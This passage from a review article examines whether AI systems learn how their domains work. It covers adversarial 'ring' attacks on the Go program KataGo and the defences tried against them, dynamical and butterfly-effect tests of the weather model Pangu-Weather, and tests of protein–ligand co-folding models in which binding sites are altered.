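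Christou and colleagues also tried to read acceleration from four of their frozen networks with a linear probe. The error was about 0.99 on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. This makes it less likely that fine-tuning explains every failure. However, a linear probe may be a poor test here because a few close planets can dominate the error. The planets orbit at average distances of 0.3 to 32 AU, so around the same star, the largest accelerations are more than 10,000 times the smallest.

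None of these transformer experiments recovers the full law from orbits with varied masses. The two-position network comes closest to recovering the force, but only for stars with the same GM. Christou and colleagues vary the masses but mainly score the direction of the force, which does not depend on mass. They leave the effect of mass on the force's strength to further tests.

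## Do Go, weather and protein systems learn how their domains work?

In the orbit experiments, researchers could use Newton's law to calculate the correct answer for every position. Such a check is rarely possible for systems built for real use, because nobody can measure the whole atmosphere, compute perfect play in Go, or list every molecule that a protein will bind. Researchers have instead looked for situations in which they can be fairly sure of the right answer.

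These systems also receive much more of the state than Othello-GPT does. A Go program's input includes the board, and a weather model's includes the wind and temperature. The systems mainly have to learn what follows from the state, so the tests examine that.

### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19 points. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group that loses its last liberty comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, so a large part of the skill is judging which groups will survive.

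KataGo, the strongest public Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and training adjusts the probabilities towards the moves that the search ranked highest and the estimate towards the actual results. The search applies the rules of capture exactly, so the network does not have to learn them, but it does have to learn to predict which groups will be captured many moves later.

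Those judgements are hard to check directly. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2024) notes that exact solvers for Go exist only for small boards and specially structured endgames. But a capture during a game shows that a group was not safe, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a way to produce such captures (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). They trained a second network, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

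Their first adversary exploited the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early. After the researchers blocked this trick, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games, so they trained a new one. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It also won 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which means it examined roughly that many positions. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

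The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by building a small group that KataGo surrounds, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then slowly surrounding the ring from outside. This took more than 100 moves in one game that an expert analysed. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, with moves that even a player with a few months' experience might find. In such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

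KataGo's developer, David Wu, suspects that the network evaluates groups by a local procedure that works for most shapes but fails on large rings. For example, the network might count liberties by passing totals from each stone to its neighbours. This counting would stop at the ends of a group that has them, but in a ring the totals would keep circulating. The network would then count the same liberties repeatedly and treat a ring in danger as safe. Large rings are rare in ordinary games, so training does little to correct the mistake.

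Wang and colleagues found some support for this inside the network. They compared two boards that differed by one stone, which closed the ring on one of them. The activations were similar at layer 25, but a few channels differed strongly at layer 26. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the activations at layer 26 in a similar way. The network therefore responds to whether the ring is closed, but the comparison doesn't show that these channels cause the misjudgement.

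More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo made 10 million visits per move. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move after 1 billion visits. The search can still fail even though it applies the rules exactly, because the network's outputs determine which continuations it explores.

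Other superhuman Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary's search still modelled its opponent as KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

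### Training against the attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from ring positions. Soon the original adversary almost never won. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it began to win again, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was the developers' own, which by then had run for longer and included more positions. The second was nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they trained a new Go program that used a transformer. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. The table gives the results of ring attacks. In all but the first two rows, the adversaries had further training against the defended program.

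| Go program | Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring positions in training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | ring positions in training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo, retrained by Tseng and colleagues | nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
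| New program | transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer's failure counts against the idea that convolutional networks cause the problem. A transformer can combine information from distant points in a single layer, yet this one misjudged rings even on an 11 × 11 board. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that only plays itself may never explore positions with rings.

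However, a lack of examples can't be the whole explanation. In the nine-round defence, 18 per cent of the training games were against an adversary, and KataGo learned to win more than 95 per cent of its games against each adversary it trained against. It still lost to new adversaries that varied the size of the ring, its location or the stones inside it. To a human player, these differences are subtle and hardly affect how to respond. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule.

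The activations in the original KataGo changed when a single stone closed a ring, so Tseng and colleagues may go too far in saying that Go programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes. The network may detect the ring but make the wrong inference from it.

They also found an attack that doesn't rely on rings. It gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating an earlier board then stops it from recapturing. This adversary won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but did less well against deeper search. The network's input marks the moves this rule forbids, so the network had this information but did not account for the rule's consequences.

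KataGo could still have a general understanding of Go despite these failures. It beats professionals in positions that neither side has seen before, which it could not do by memorising games. But as with the chess models that broke rules under attack, success in ordinary games does not establish that its judgements hold for every legal position. This is true even though it plays far better than people, because strong opponents would seldom think of playing as badly as the adversary does.

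### Disturbing a steady atmosphere

Unlike Othello-GPT, AI weather models learn to predict the next state directly. One of them, Pangu-Weather, learned from 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. It takes the wind, temperature, humidity and pressure across the globe and predicts the same quantities 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours later, using a separate network for each interval. Its forecasts are slightly better than those of the leading physics-based model on standard measures, although nothing in its training enforces the laws of physics.

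To find out whether it had learned some of those laws anyway, Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, disturbed an artificial atmosphere in ways whose effects meteorologists already know. They started from x̄, the average state of the atmosphere for a season. Pangu-Weather would normally change this state over time, so they subtracted that change at every step:

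xₜ₊₁ = N(xₜ) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

N is the network, xₜ is the state at step t, and f is an optional push, such as extra heat. If xₜ = x̄ and f = 0, then xₜ₊₁ = x̄ and nothing ever changes. Any later change must therefore come from the disturbance that the researchers add. They ran four experiments:

- They heated the air over part of the tropics by 0.1 °C a day. Over 20 days, this produced the expected wind pattern near the heating and a train of waves reaching far outside the tropics.
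- They added a trough of low pressure high above the western North Pacific in winter. It developed into realistic storms with fronts, and smaller storms called polar lows formed behind it. In summer conditions, the storms were much weaker and no polar lows formed.
- They lowered the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about halfway up the atmosphere by mass, by up to 100 metres in one region, without making the matching changes in wind and temperature.
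- They added an area of low pressure over the subtropical Atlantic. It grew into a hurricane only if its pressure started at least about 5 hPa below normal. When they removed all water vapour from the air, a disturbance that had previously grown quickly died out.

The third experiment is probably the hardest to pass by matching familiar patterns, because outside the tropics the wind is normally close to balance with the pressure. Air should first accelerate towards the low pressure, then turn to the right because of the Earth's rotation, until it blows along the lines of equal height. Hakim and Masanam used Pangu-Weather's networks for one, three and six hours. The predicted wind reached about 5 metres per second after one hour and 10 after three, turning clockwise throughout, and was nearly parallel to those lines after six. The developers trained these networks separately, so their forecasts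 are unlikely to agree on the turning wind by accident.

In every experiment Hakim and Masanam ran, the effects of a local disturbance spread outwards realistically. They had expected the disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in training prevents this. They conclude that the model "encodes realistic physics".

This is good evidence that Pangu-Weather learned more than a list of past weather maps. But the results were judged mostly by eye, and the same experiments were not run in a physics-based model, so the responses could be too strong or too slow without anyone noticing. The training data also contain many real cases of tropical heating and Pacific storms, so the model may have learned the typical response to each without learning a law that covers both. It could also have learned that hurricanes don't form in dry air without representing how condensing water heats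 a storm.

### The growth of tiny errors

The atmosphere is chaotic, so two nearly identical states eventually develop into quite different weather. In physics-based simulations, the smallest differences grow fastest. They double repeatedly in storm clouds within hours, then spread to larger scales, and after about two weeks even the largest weather patterns differ. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it would limit forecasts even if measurements were almost perfect.

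Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested Pangu-Weather for it. They ran five forecasts from slightly different starting states and measured how far the winds diverged:

DKE = var(u) + var(v)

Here u and v are the eastward and northward winds, and the variance is taken over the five forecasts. The researchers first used differences as large as the current uncertainty about the state of the atmosphere, then differences 1,000 times smaller. They also ran the physics-based model ICON for comparison.

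With the larger initial differences, the two models roughly agreed. With the tiny ones, the spread in ICON grew extremely fast at first, but the spread in Pangu-Weather grew by a factor of only 3.1 in three days. By then it was too small by five orders of magnitude, although Pangu-Weather's forecasts were about as accurate as ICON's.

After the first day, the variance in Pangu-Weather grew about 2.2-fold per day, however large it already was. At that rate, every tenfold reduction in the starting error would extend the useful forecast by almost six days, without limit. ICON and the theory instead predict that each further reduction gains less than the one before.

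Selz and Craig later tested six AI models of very different designs in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). None reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed no rapid growth at all. In others, small differences grew fast because of numerical noise, and for some models the growth depended on whether the calculation ran on an ordinary processor or a graphics chip. A test that measured only the speed of growth would have wrongly suggested that these models had learned the physics.

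Newer models that produce many possible forecasts from one starting state share part of the problem. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them with a physics-based ensemble. In all four, differences between forecasts moved to larger scales over time, as they should, but the models struggled to reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales. Only NeuralGCM transferred energy from small to large scales as expected, though it had too little energy at intermediate scales. NeuralGCM computes large-scale air flow from physical equations and uses a neural network only for smaller processes.

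These three studies start their forecasts on 26 June 2021, a date chosen for its strong storms over North America. The forecasts cover the whole globe, so they include many kinds of weather, but the exact growth rates could differ on other dates.

### Missing scales in the training data

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to the training data, which leave out the small, fast processes where errors grow most quickly. The researchers tested this in Lorenz 96, a simplified system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. They trained six forecasting networks of the same design, varying only how often they recorded the system and whether the data included the fast variables.

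Networks that received only the slow variables at long intervals made accurate forecasts but had no butterfly effect. In networks that received all the variables at every time step, small differences in the starting state grew rapidly, much as in the true system, but the forecasts of the slow variables had about seven times the error. So a neural network can learn rapid error growth from data that contain it, but it can forecast accurately without it, and doing so may even be easier.

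Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran its 24-hour network repeatedly, forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days and small differences grew slowly. With the 1-hour network, small differences grew much faster, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret because the 1-hour network takes 24 steps to cover a day, so its errors have more chances to build up. The researchers don't claim that the rapid growth of differences in the 1-hour network is the true butterfly effect. In physics-based simulations, the fastest early growth occurs where there is rain, but this was not always the case in the network.

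They also trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. Running physical equations backwards fails quickly, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past and small errors grow rapidly. A network trained on ERA5 still made useful predictions up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. With the full Lorenz 96 data, backward prediction broke down, as expected.

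In the real atmosphere, small scales affect large ones even if the data do not show them, so training on blurred data does not necessarily mean that the weather models have learned the correct physics of a blurred atmosphere. In Lorenz 96, the true slow variables diverge about eight times as fast as they do in the network trained on them alone. That network learned the average effect of the missing variables but not the uncertainty they cause.

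This matters little for daily forecasting at present. Selz and Craig estimate that uncertainty about the starting state would have to fall to 10 to 20 per cent of its current level before the butterfly effect became the main source of error. It matters more to anyone who uses an AI model to find out how far ahead weather can be predicted, because the model would give the wrong answer.

### Storms outside the record

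Physical laws also apply to storms stronger than any on record, so another test is whether a model can forecast weather more extreme than any in its training data. In 2025, Sun, Hassanzadeh and others examined this for tropical cyclones. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite the result as evidence that AI models can't forecast unprecedented extremes, but they also report that the models can "translocate", or apply what they learned from similar events in one region to another. A model may therefore be able to forecast a storm that is unprecedented in one region if similar storms have occurred elsewhere. This suggests that what the models learn about storms carries over between regions, but not to storms much stronger than those in the training data.

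Storms can also take unusual paths. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined cyclones from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted their tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse than those models on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

More recent models do better on cyclones in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three leading probabilistic models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The models in operational use outperformed a physics-based ensemble, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. This weakens the suspicion that AI models do well on average only because they forecast ordinary weather well. It doesn't show that they can forecast storms beyond the range of their training data, because most of the 178 cyclones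 were probably within it.

The same study found evidence that the models follow their training data closely. Developers had first trained the operational models on ERA5, then fine-tuned them on the more recent analyses that the European weather centre uses to start its forecasts. The strengths of the predicted cyclones stayed close to those in ERA5, but the relationship between a cyclone's wind and its pressure matched the newer data, apparently because of the fine-tuning.

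### Ligands in altered binding sites

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein, called a binding site. A small molecule that binds this way is called a ligand. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, predict the positions of the protein's and the ligand's atoms together. They learn from structures that scientists have determined by experiment.

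They do well on standard tests. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand correctly in 80.5 per cent of cases on the PoseBusters benchmark, and in 93.2 per cent when the researchers specified the pocket. A placement is counted as correct if the typical distance between predicted and true atom positions (the root-mean-square deviation) is at most 2 ångströms, about the length of one or two chemical bonds.

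A model could reach such scores by learning the forces that hold a ligand in place, or by recognising a familiar protein and putting the ligand where similar ligands have been found. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations by changing the input in ways that should change the answer. For example, they altered the amino acids of a binding site so that the ligand should no longer bind. A model that relies on forces between atoms should then predict that the ligand leaves the pocket or at least moves, while one that relies on the protein's overall resemblance to known proteins may leave the ligand where it was.

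Masters and colleagues found that the models' predictions departed markedly from the expected physical behaviour, and conclude that the models may be overfitted, meaning they rely on particular features of their training data. Their test resembles editing a disc in Othello-GPT, except that the researchers change the input instead of the activations. It shows whether the predictions depend on physically important features, but not what the network represents internally.

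The test may be somewhat unfair to the models. Experimental structures of a protein with its ligand exist only for pairs that bind, so the training data contain few examples of ligands that don't. The models also have to put the ligand somewhere, and the old pocket may be the least bad choice even if binding there is unlikely. A sharp fall in the model's confidence would then be better evidence than the ligand's position that the model had detected the change. But these limitations don't excuse physically impossible predictions, such as those with overlapping atoms.

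Other evidence suggests that the models rely on similarity. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* found that, on every measure of success it used, their accuracy depends strongly on how closely a test case resembles the training data. When a prediction was wrong, the model had either never generated the correct position or had generated it but ranked another one higher.

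Almost any learner does better on familiar cases, so this pattern does not prove that the models have learned no physics. Tests with altered binding sites provide more direct evidence, because the altered protein may closely resemble a familiar one even though the right answer is different.

Poor scores on such tests also don't make a model useless. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes an earlier case with AlphaFold 2, which predicts the protein without the ligand. Researchers fitted known ligands less accurately into its predicted structures than into experimental ones, but searches for new ligands gave results similar in number and quality with both kinds of structure. The predicted structures may have been other shapes that the protein can take and that suit different ligands, so a prediction can disagree with one experimental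 structure without being physically wrong.

### Known states and known responses

Most of the tests in Othello and Manhattan require knowing the exact state. The tests of Go, weather and protein systems use less information about the state, but each uses a different source for the right answer.

| Test | What researchers need to know | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ring attack in Go | the board and the rules | the capture and the final score |
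| Disturbed atmosphere | the usual response to a disturbance | theory and earlier observations |
| Growth of tiny errors | how fast small differences should grow | physics-based simulations |
| Cyclone forecasts | where the storm went and how strong it was | later observations and reconstructions |
| Altered binding site | that the change should prevent binding | chemistry, or a new experiment |

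The Go result is the most certain, because no one can dispute a capture. The weather result on tiny errors is less certain, because nobody can observe two almost identical atmospheres side by side. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that a disagreement with a simulation does not by itself prove an AI model wrong. A protein with a changed binding site might still hold the ligand weakly, and only an experiment could rule that out.

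More explanations also remain possible when researchers know the response but not the full state. Hakim and Masanam showed that Pangu-Weather's wind turns as it should, but many internal computations could produce that turn. In the taxi models, by contrast, researchers could find out why a model went wrong by comparing its record of its position with the true intersection at every move.

Pangu-Weather is the clearest case of a system that matches the physics in one test but not in another. Its response to a large disturbance is roughly right, but its response to a tiny one is badly wrong. These results are compatible because the training data show the large-scale response but mostly leave out the processes behind the rapid growth of tiny errors. KataGo and AlphaFold 3 also have mixed results, but their successes come from ordinary performance tests, which are weaker evidence that they have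 learned how their domains work.

The three kinds of system may also need different remedies. Training KataGo on more varied rings of stones made it harder to beat but still vulnerable. Co-folding models might improve if they were trained on examples of ligands that do not bind. Adding the missing detail to weather models could make their physics more realistic but their forecasts less accurate, at least with current methods.
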